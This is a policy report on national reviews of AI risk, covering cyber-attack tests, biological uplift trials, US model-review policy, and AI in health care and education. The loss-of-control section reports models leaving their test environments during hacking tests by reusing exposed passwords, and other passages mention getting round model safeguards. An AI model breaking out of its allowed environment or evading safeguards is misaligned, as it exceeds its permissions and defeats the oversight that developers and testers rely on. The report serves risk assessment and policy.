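A national security review has to cover five risks: cyber attacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, the progress of rival states, and dependence on models that another country can switch off. Some of the evidence is held by government testers, notably AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. Companies and intelligence agencies have much of the rest.

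| Risk | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Tests on simulated networks; records of real attacks | AISI, CAISI and developers; the NCSC and victims |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Trials of how much AI helps people; intelligence on who wants such weapons | Developers and outside researchers; intelligence agencies |
| Loss of control | Incidents in which a model left its test environment | Developers and testers |
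| Rival states' progress | Tests of foreign models that anyone can download; intelligence on the rest | Testing bodies; intelligence agencies |
| Dependence on foreign models | Lists of which services rely on which model | Departments, suppliers and operators of essential services |

### What the Zero Energy test means for real networks

The best public evidence on cyber attacks is AISI's test of OpenAI's models on a test network called Zero Energy, which imitates the office systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin, AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no weak route built in on purpose.

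| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence for such a small test. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do on its networks before.

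Some test conditions made the attack easier than it would be in real life, including the absence of the models' usual cyber safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The roughly one in twelve requests that still got through with Astra are more useful to someone who needs a single answer than to someone who needs the model to cooperate for 15 hours. But safeguards don't help if a criminal steals the model or if a freely downloadable one becomes as capable, and a review that looks several years ahead has to consider both.

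Zero Energy also had automated controls but no security staff watching for intruders. A bank with a round-the-clock security team would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra at work. The test conditions were much closer to those at a small council on a Sunday night, when no security staff are on duty.

The misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The result is therefore better evidence that models can move through a network than that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version. This distinction will matter little for many victims, because criminals can buy stolen passwords or trick an employee into letting them in.

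Other conditions made the test harder than real life. The models had no internet access, and the network followed many good practices that ordinary companies neglect. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. AISI regards its results as a minimum for what these models can do.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, describes a more gradual improvement. On one of the company's test suites, which uses real software and hardware, the success rate rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category. The older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough. Still, these scores help correct the impression that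 AI can now break into anything.

Records of real attacks are less dramatic still. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses to match the large number that companies were finding and fixing (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. In the agency's view, however, none of the weaknesses involved were new and the tools gave attackers no new abilities (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

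So far, criminals are mostly using AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply, which can still be very harmful. At $168 an attempt, a gang could attack a thousand networks for $168,000. If defenders stopped 99% of the attempts, the gang would still get into ten networks at $16,800 each, far less than a large company might pay in ransom. The evidence justifies a higher rating for attacks on organisations whose networks nobody monitors at night. It is much less informative about well-staffed targets such as big banks, which reviewers should rate separately.

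### Biological and chemical weapons

Studies of biological misuse give different answers depending on whether people work at a screen or at a laboratory bench.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who could use AI models with beginners who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to weapons risk. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 6.9 times. They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four sets that experts had taken. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

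*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site. The group randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI models or with only the internet on a series of laboratory tasks that stand in for work with a virus. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group (roughly five), so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling.

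The most likely explanation for the gap is that beginners who understand a procedure still lack the practical skill to carry it out. This is only partly reassuring, because the trial ended in August 2025 and its models are several generations old. It also tested only beginners, whereas a trained biologist with bad intentions already has the practical skill and might gain more from a model that supplies missing knowledge.

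There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. The OPCW's experts have warned about the use of AI to design toxic chemicals, but nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial.

A government can learn things that university researchers can't. Its intelligence agencies may know which groups want such weapons, and it can ask companies that make DNA to order about suspicious requests. It can also test models without their usual refusals. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards under agreements that CAISI signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

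Repeating the bench trial every year with the same tasks and the latest models would be the most useful addition. Nine successes in a single trial are too few to support firm conclusions. Results from several years could show whether the practical barrier is falling, and a minister could then put more money into screening DNA orders before the barrier disappears.

### Loss of control, rival states and foreign models

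Officials can score a sudden loss of control the way they score other emergencies once they choose a specific scenario, and they can now base one on some real incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real computer systems during security tests in the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

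The incidents happened during hacking tests, in which the models were supposed to attack something, so they are better evidence of leaky test environments than of models with aims of their own. It is still worrying that, within a few months, four of the world's best-funded developers failed to keep a model inside its test. Reviewers need the full logs, which the developers hold, to tell whether a model misunderstood the limits of a test or ignored them.

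Officials can start judging rival states' progress by testing models that anyone can download. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind leading American models in performance and security. Such tests cover only released models, so intelligence agencies have to estimate the rest, including unreleased models, supplies of advanced chips and military uses of AI. These estimates will be uncertain, so the review should publish a range for how many months behind or ahead a rival is and record how that range changes between editions.

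A rival's models can also do harm that the rival never intended. The NCSC describes criminals using cheap open models, so a company that publishes a capable open model in one country can strengthen gangs in another.

Dependence on foreign models is a different problem for the United States than for Britain. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that Congress has barred the Defense Department from using AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research. If the British government barred American models in the same way, it would have to give up most of the best models.

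A review also can't count on much warning of government action against a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the June order against Anthropic's models was apparently prompted by a report of a way round their safeguards, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. A review can still prepare for such a decision by gathering evidence on which public services use which model, how long each could manage without it, and what it would use instead. Departments could collect this by adding a few questions to their contracts.

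The evidence for the review has the same weakness. AISI tests American models with the permission of the companies that make them, and no British law guarantees that this permission will continue.

### How the United States reviews models

The United States has built a national security review for individual models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It works in four steps:

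1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides. The decision rests on classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director consults other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
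4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permission for new models.

The order is better designed than a simple test before release, because it links the tests to defence. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and get fixes to those who need them, and gives the Treasury a leading role in it. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber security tools. Funding is less certain, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

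The same analysis lists ways a review could miss dangerous models. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Thirty days should be enough for a first round of cyber tests, since it is about 47 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, but it would be far too short for a new trial like Active Site's.

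The system may not be fully voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's strongest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July it got the go-ahead for a wider release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group generally friendlier to the technology industry, reaches much the same conclusion.

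The critics have a point about the law. Just Security explains that the president could not have created a compulsory system without using an existing statute or asking Congress for a new one. Export control law exists, but Transformer argues that officials used it for something it was not designed to do. Even when a review is voluntary, a developer that has seen a competitor lose its customers overnight may not feel free to refuse.

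### Should the American framework be secret?

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Fortune (2026) found that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that outsiders did not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

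CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same in mid-October. Conner adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a great deal to AISI.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign spies could learn which kinds of attack the agency thinks about most. De Mooy (2026), one of the framework's more careful critics, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that some technical detail should stay classified.

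But this protects the methods, not the threshold. De Mooy points out that American export rules have included public limits for decades, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could name the abilities that trigger a review, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, without revealing how it tests for them. AISI published its success rates, costs and test conditions for Zero Energy, and it is hard to see how an attacker would gain much from them.

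Critics also object that the framework covers only cyber capabilities. As written, the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a weapon. The AI Now Institute says the leaked material omits many core safety concerns. The government can examine other dangers through CAISI, whose agreements with developers are not limited to hacking, and it is sensible to start with the risk that officials can measure best. But outsiders can't check whether CAISI is filling the gap. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

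The remaining issue is the lack of public reporting. Supporters of the voluntary approach worry that more demands would drive companies away. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models since 2024 though no law requires it, and warns that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political weapon for whoever is in power. Companies have cooperated, but since June it has been harder to tell why. Those that joined in August may have seen the value of the tests, or they may have feared that what happened to Anthropic would happen to them.

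In either case, De Mooy mainly asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. This is a modest request, and the figures would reveal no company's secrets, so the fear of losing cooperation is a poor reason to withhold them. Without them, Congress can't tell how many models the reviewers examined.

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about errors. The NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision on which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The group proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, with officials still making the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. An extra check would take up part of the 30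 days, but reviewing the tests once a year, instead of every model, would avoid most of the delay.

### Reviewing the country as well as the model

A president could not judge how safe the country is even from a perfect review of every new model, because the danger also depends on the country's defences. De Mooy argues that abilities increasingly come from several models working together with shared tools and data. Testing each model alone could miss these abilities.

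| | Review of a model | Review of the national picture |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What could this model do in the wrong hands? | How likely is serious harm to the country, and how bad would it be? |
| Timing | Before release | On a set date, or when a trigger is met |
| Evidence | Tests of the model and its safeguards | Test results, intelligence, incident records and the state of defences |
| Possible response | Stronger safeguards, early access for defenders | Money, new laws, contingency plans |
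| What it can miss | Foreign models that no one submits; weak defences | A new model released between editions |

The national review should use the results of the model reviews, but the work is different enough to need separate teams. People who test a model have days to reach a view and must know the model in detail. Those who assess the country need months, and most of their questions are for hospitals, water companies and intelligence agencies. The NCSC already works this way on cyber threats, combining classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources in its assessments, as it explains in its projections to 2028.

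The United States will soon have an official study that covers more than one AI model. In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must shape the department's strategy for advanced AI, analyse how the technology is developing and what effects it has, work out what resources are needed, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The act also asks it to consider AI more capable than any existing system and how far adversaries have progressed in AI.

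This arrangement has several features of a periodic review, including a named owner, a deadline and a recipient that controls the budget. But the act requires only one report, and the committee is due to close at the end of 2027. The committee's subject is the armed forces, so even an excellent report could leave out water companies. Congress could learn much more by asking for the same assessment every year, with the first report as a baseline.

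Small countries can't copy most of this. Ireland has no frontier developer to call in for a meeting, and it would struggle to build its own Zero Energy. Its National Cyber Security Centre has instead studied how Irish public bodies use AI, which Irish officials are better placed to find out than anyone abroad. Its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) is based on a literature review, a survey of public bodies and follow-up interviews. It sets out who might attack, what they might want and what could go wrong at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement.

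Most of the bodies that responded plan to use more AI in the next twelve months, but few have monitoring designed for it, and they struggle to find staff who can manage its security. Half of the respondents give only some employees access to cloud-hosted chatbots. This can be sensible caution, but it can also lead other employees to use chatbots without permission, which respondents named as a current concern. The centre has published guidelines on security measures alongside the assessment, partly because public bodies asked for them.

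The assessment is much narrower than a national review. It covers the risks that public bodies take on when they adopt AI, so it largely excludes criminals' use of AI against bodies that have not adopted it. It also relies on organisations to describe their own security, and those with the worst security may know the least about it. An earlier Irish assessment listed AI as a systemic risk for the country, so Ireland already has a national document that could combine the two kinds of evidence.

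Ireland could take its estimates of what models can do from AISI and other foreign testers, and focus its own work on how exposed its own bodies are. It already has a questionnaire and a list of recipients. In the next survey, it could ask each body who monitors its network at night and how long the body could keep working if it lost its main AI supplier.

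## Reviewing the risks in health care

Most rich countries already have a regulator for medical devices, such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. These regulators decide whether a product is safe enough for the use its maker has stated. That works fairly well for software that looks for tumours in scans, but badly for a general-purpose chatbot that nobody submitted as a medical product, even if millions of people ask it about their chest pain. A periodic review could cover such chatbots.

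*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A chatbot's answer can therefore lead a sick person to stay home without any doctor knowing they are ill.

Models also change after approval. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers froze their chatbot before enrolling patients, so that everyone used the same version, but companies can update public chatbots at any time. The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for future changes with the original application, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of such devices in real use. British rules that took effect in June 2025 require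 manufacturers to monitor a device's safety throughout its life, and that September the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care.

All of this starts from products that count as devices. A review would instead examine what is harming patients, whatever the software's legal status. It would have to cover wrong advice to the public, clinicians who rely too heavily on AI, tools that work worse for some groups, loss of privacy, and hospitals that lose their systems to an attack or outage.

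### Why a good chatbot may not help its users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people make medical decisions. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant received one or two of ten doctor-written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

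| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| AI "patients" using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. They did worse at naming conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times their odds of success.

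Users did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge, for two reasons. First, people left out symptoms or the models misread them, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Second, users struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which about a third were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

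Reviewers can't substitute a developer's exam results for tests with real users. Bean and colleagues found cases where a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions but its users scored below 20% on the same medical conditions. AI "patients" weren't an adequate substitute for human participants either, because they did better than real people and their results only weakly predicted how real people would do.

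The three models are now very old, and a newer one might ask better questions. The participants were also acting a part for £2.25 each, and someone who is really in pain may describe it more carefully, or less. But three newer studies from 2026 don't settle whether the gap has closed:

- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. Clinicians rated two chatbots designed to prepare patients for an appointment as more thorough than a basic chatbot and about as safe, and their users more often felt prepared. All three groups used a chatbot, though, and the survey came straight after the conversation, so the trial can't show whether anyone's care improved.
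- Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors who supervised the conversations never needed to halt one for safety reasons. They did step in to correct the chatbot or add something in up to six of them, and the researchers had no comparison group.
- Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a more encouraging study, in which a symptom-checking platform left patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of health services. A purpose-built checker may do better than a general chatbot because patients don't have to guess which symptoms to mention.

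The wider literature is limited. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that evidence on people's use of chatbots for self-diagnosis rests largely on what they intend to do rather than what they did. A health department could fill much of this gap by repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment every year with the latest models. Fees for the original participants came to only about £3,000, although staff and software would cost far more.

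### One test, several failure rates

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. To test it, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways, and told the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported in February 2026 that the chatbot had undertriaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

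The 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses to just four cases. These covered two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous build-up of acid in a diabetic patient's blood, each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. It doesn't miss half of all emergencies, but it seems to have trouble with patients who are getting worse but don't yet look desperately ill.

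Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then gave the same four cases to six other models in different formats:

| Format | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style question, answer by letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer by letter | 21% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer in free text | 50% |

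Every free-text "failure" was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the four-level scale counts as less than an emergency. That advice could harm someone struggling to breathe, but it is much better than advice to wait two days. A government that changed the format between editions could report that chatbots had become three times as dangerous when only the scoring had changed. Reviewers should keep at least one format fixed, run a second alongside it, and publish the chatbots' answers so that doctors can judge them.

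Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a fault that doesn't depend on a scale. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user has suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the message also included normal test results. It appeared in only four of 14 other cases. Officials could repeat this check after every major update at very little cost.

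### Doctors who accept a wrong answer

Doctors should be better than patients at spotting bad advice, and on average they benefit from AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

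The sources made the doctors more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the cases with misleading sources may have been harder. Even so, developers often present citations as a safety feature, and if a hospital buys a tool for that reason, the citations could lead its doctors to make some extra errors.

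*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and deliberately got 12 of the last 40 wrong, probably far more than a hospital would accept from a real product. The experiment therefore shows how doctors respond to bad suggestions, but it doesn't measure how often they will see them.

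A review should ask hospitals how many right answers clinicians gave up, since an average can hide this number. Hospitals could measure it in training sessions by slipping known errors into old cases. If they ran the same session every year, they might also notice whether junior doctors were getting worse at working alone.

### Unequal performance, privacy and lost systems

Researchers often report no significant difference between groups, but this doesn't show that a tool treats the groups equally. Ramaswamy and colleagues found undertriage in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. Their data are consistent with anything from a rate 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher. Tests need many more cases from the groups that officials worry about, and a random sample of users won't supply them.

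The Delphi panel named privacy among the main AI risks in health care, and that risk depends heavily on who runs the tool. American health privacy law mainly binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't cover what someone types into a public chatbot. Reviewers could ask the largest developers how long they keep health conversations, who else receives them, and how many breaches they have had.

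Hospital disruption is the most familiar of the five risks. BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age* gives the example of a ransomware attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack disrupted thousands of appointments, and King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike locked many English family doctors out of their records, with no attacker involved.

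Neither incident needed AI, but AI makes attacks cheaper and is another system that hospitals could lose access to. The most useful figure for planning is how many hours each hospital can work safely without blood tests, electronic records or its main AI tool. Managers' written estimates tend to be optimistic. A drill in which one ward works a shift without one of these, with staff ready to restore it, would give a more accurate estimate.

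### What the Health Security Risk Assessment offers

Britain already has a national review of health risks that could cover some AI risks. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) in June. It covers 22 risks over five years. Most are infections, and the others include extreme heat, extreme cold and a bad winter. None concerns AI or cyber attacks.

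Its method is more detailed than the national register's in ways that would help with AI. Before writing a scenario, analysts list the forces that will shape the risk over the five years and state how they assume each would behave in a bad case. For AI triage, one force might be the share of patients who ask a chatbot first. If that share doubles, the next team knows which part of the scenario to rewrite. Analysts also judge whether a risk would fall harder on five groups, including ethnic minorities and people in care homes. They record an "information gap" where they have no evidence, as would be the case for race and chatbot triage.

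Two of the agency's rules would exclude most AI harms. First, it considers only acute risks. If bad chatbot advice led to one death a week, each in a different town, the 260 deaths over five years would be enough for a "moderate" score of 3 on the agency's scale, but there would be no single event to put in a scenario. Second, the agency declined to score "Disease X", an unknown future infection, because it thought its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. Officials could reject a new kind of AI failure for the same reason.

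The loss of hospital systems would fit the next edition as it stands. For wrong advice from AI, the health department needs a regular measurement, which incident reports alone won't provide. The MHRA and the FDA collect reports of harm from devices, but someone has to suspect the device before they report it. A patient who delayed seeking care because of a chatbot may never mention it, and a doctor may never ask. For two weeks a year, emergency departments could ask every patient whether they had consulted an AI tool and what it had advised.

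### Utah's acne prescriptions

Regulators can also learn by allowing a tool to be introduced gradually. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

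The terms are stricter than those for a public chatbot. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission lasts 12 months, and the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. It may not sell patients' data. It may show patients clearly labeled advertisements for specific products, which is a little surprising in a service that prescribes.

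How much would 100 prescriptions without a serious error prove? If the true rate of serious error is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 100 cases pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 such cases it could be as high as 0.6%. Similarly, Google's chatbot had 98 conversations without a safety stop, but it could still need one in about one in 33 conversations.

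The next table shows how likely reviewers are to come across at least one serious error. The last column assumes that a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week for a year, which is an invented figure.

| True rate of serious error | In 100 cases | In 500 cases | In 1,040 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Utah's first two stages would almost certainly catch a system that often prescribes badly, but they would probably miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes will cause nothing worse than a rash, but not for a heart drug given to a million people, where the same rate would mean 1,000 serious errors.

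The evidence is weaker for smaller groups. If one patient in ten has dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, the first 500 cases include about 50 such patients. Even with no errors in those 50 cases, the true error rate for these patients could still be nearly 6%. After an update, the earlier cases may also be a poor guide to how the new version performs.

Some errors won't show up in any sample of cases that reviewers check. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, but if a patient forgets to mention that she is pregnant, a doctor who reads the same form as the AI can't tell. To find such errors, reviewers would have to contact patients a few weeks later or match prescriptions against hospital records.

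Utah's other pilots use larger numbers. In Doctronic's pilot, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is sensible, because 250 safe renewals of an allergy pill don't show that renewals of a blood thinner will be safe. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a third company, Legion, must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Legion also sends the state monthly figures on complaints and harm. It would pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, but its true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 3.6%.

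In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it and that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), relays the broader criticism that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous.

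The board was right that the state should have consulted it first. The complaint about episodic review is harder to accept fully, because having a doctor check every prescription indefinitely would remove most of the saving. It would be better to return the system to full review after each major update or new drug. The weekly sample could also combine a random group, used to estimate the overall error rate, with a group of patients at special risk, such as those who take several other medicines.

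### What delay costs

Careful review takes time, and errors in ordinary care continue to harm patients in the meantime. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million Americans a year. If AI could prevent even 1% of these cases, a year's delay would leave about 5,000 more people dead or permanently disabled.

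The best evidence on whether AI can help clinicians avoid errors comes from Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o checks clinicians' notes during a visit. One clinician credits the tool with helping her catch a child's heart defect she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). In an earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

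A later randomised trial included more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but that patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

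Those figures don't show that the tool is useless. If the patients were divided evenly between the groups and their results were independent, the trial's results would be consistent with anything from about 4 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 8 more. The trial could not have distinguished a tool that spared one patient in 1,000 from one that harmed one in 1,000. Detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

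No single clinic chain can run a trial that large, but a national health service could do it while introducing the tool. It would randomly choose half of its clinics to get the tool in the first year, then compare their patients' records with those of the other half. Few health services could install new software everywhere at once, so the wait would do patients little harm. The case for waiting is even weaker where patients would otherwise get no care, but stronger for a tool whose mistakes can kill within hours. For each tool they hold back, reviewers should therefore estimate how many patients the delay will harm, using the same scales and stating their confidence in the same way as they do for the tool's own errors.

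## Reviewing the risks in education

Harm to learning is mostly a chronic risk, so there will rarely be an event that triggers an early review. A hospital that loses its records finds out within minutes, but a pupil who lets a chatbot do two years of algebra homework may get good marks throughout. When the pupil then does badly in the exam, the school can just as easily blame phones or the pandemic.

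Schools also see little of how pupils use AI at home. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, a recurring test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in member countries said they used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Only 14% never or almost never used them for any of the schoolwork the survey asked about, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

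Reviewers therefore have to go looking for the harm, and they need a different measurement for each kind:

| Risk | What could go wrong | What officials could measure each year |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker learning | Pupils finish the work without learning how to do it | Scores on a test taken without AI |
| Unreliable qualifications | Marks reflect the tool more than the pupil | The gap between coursework marks and supervised exam marks |
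| Harm from chatbots | A child comes to depend on a chatbot, or gets a dangerous reply in a crisis | Safeguarding reports; replies to a fixed set of test messages |
| Unequal access | Richer pupils get better tools and better teaching about them | AI use, and lessons in checking AI answers, by family income |

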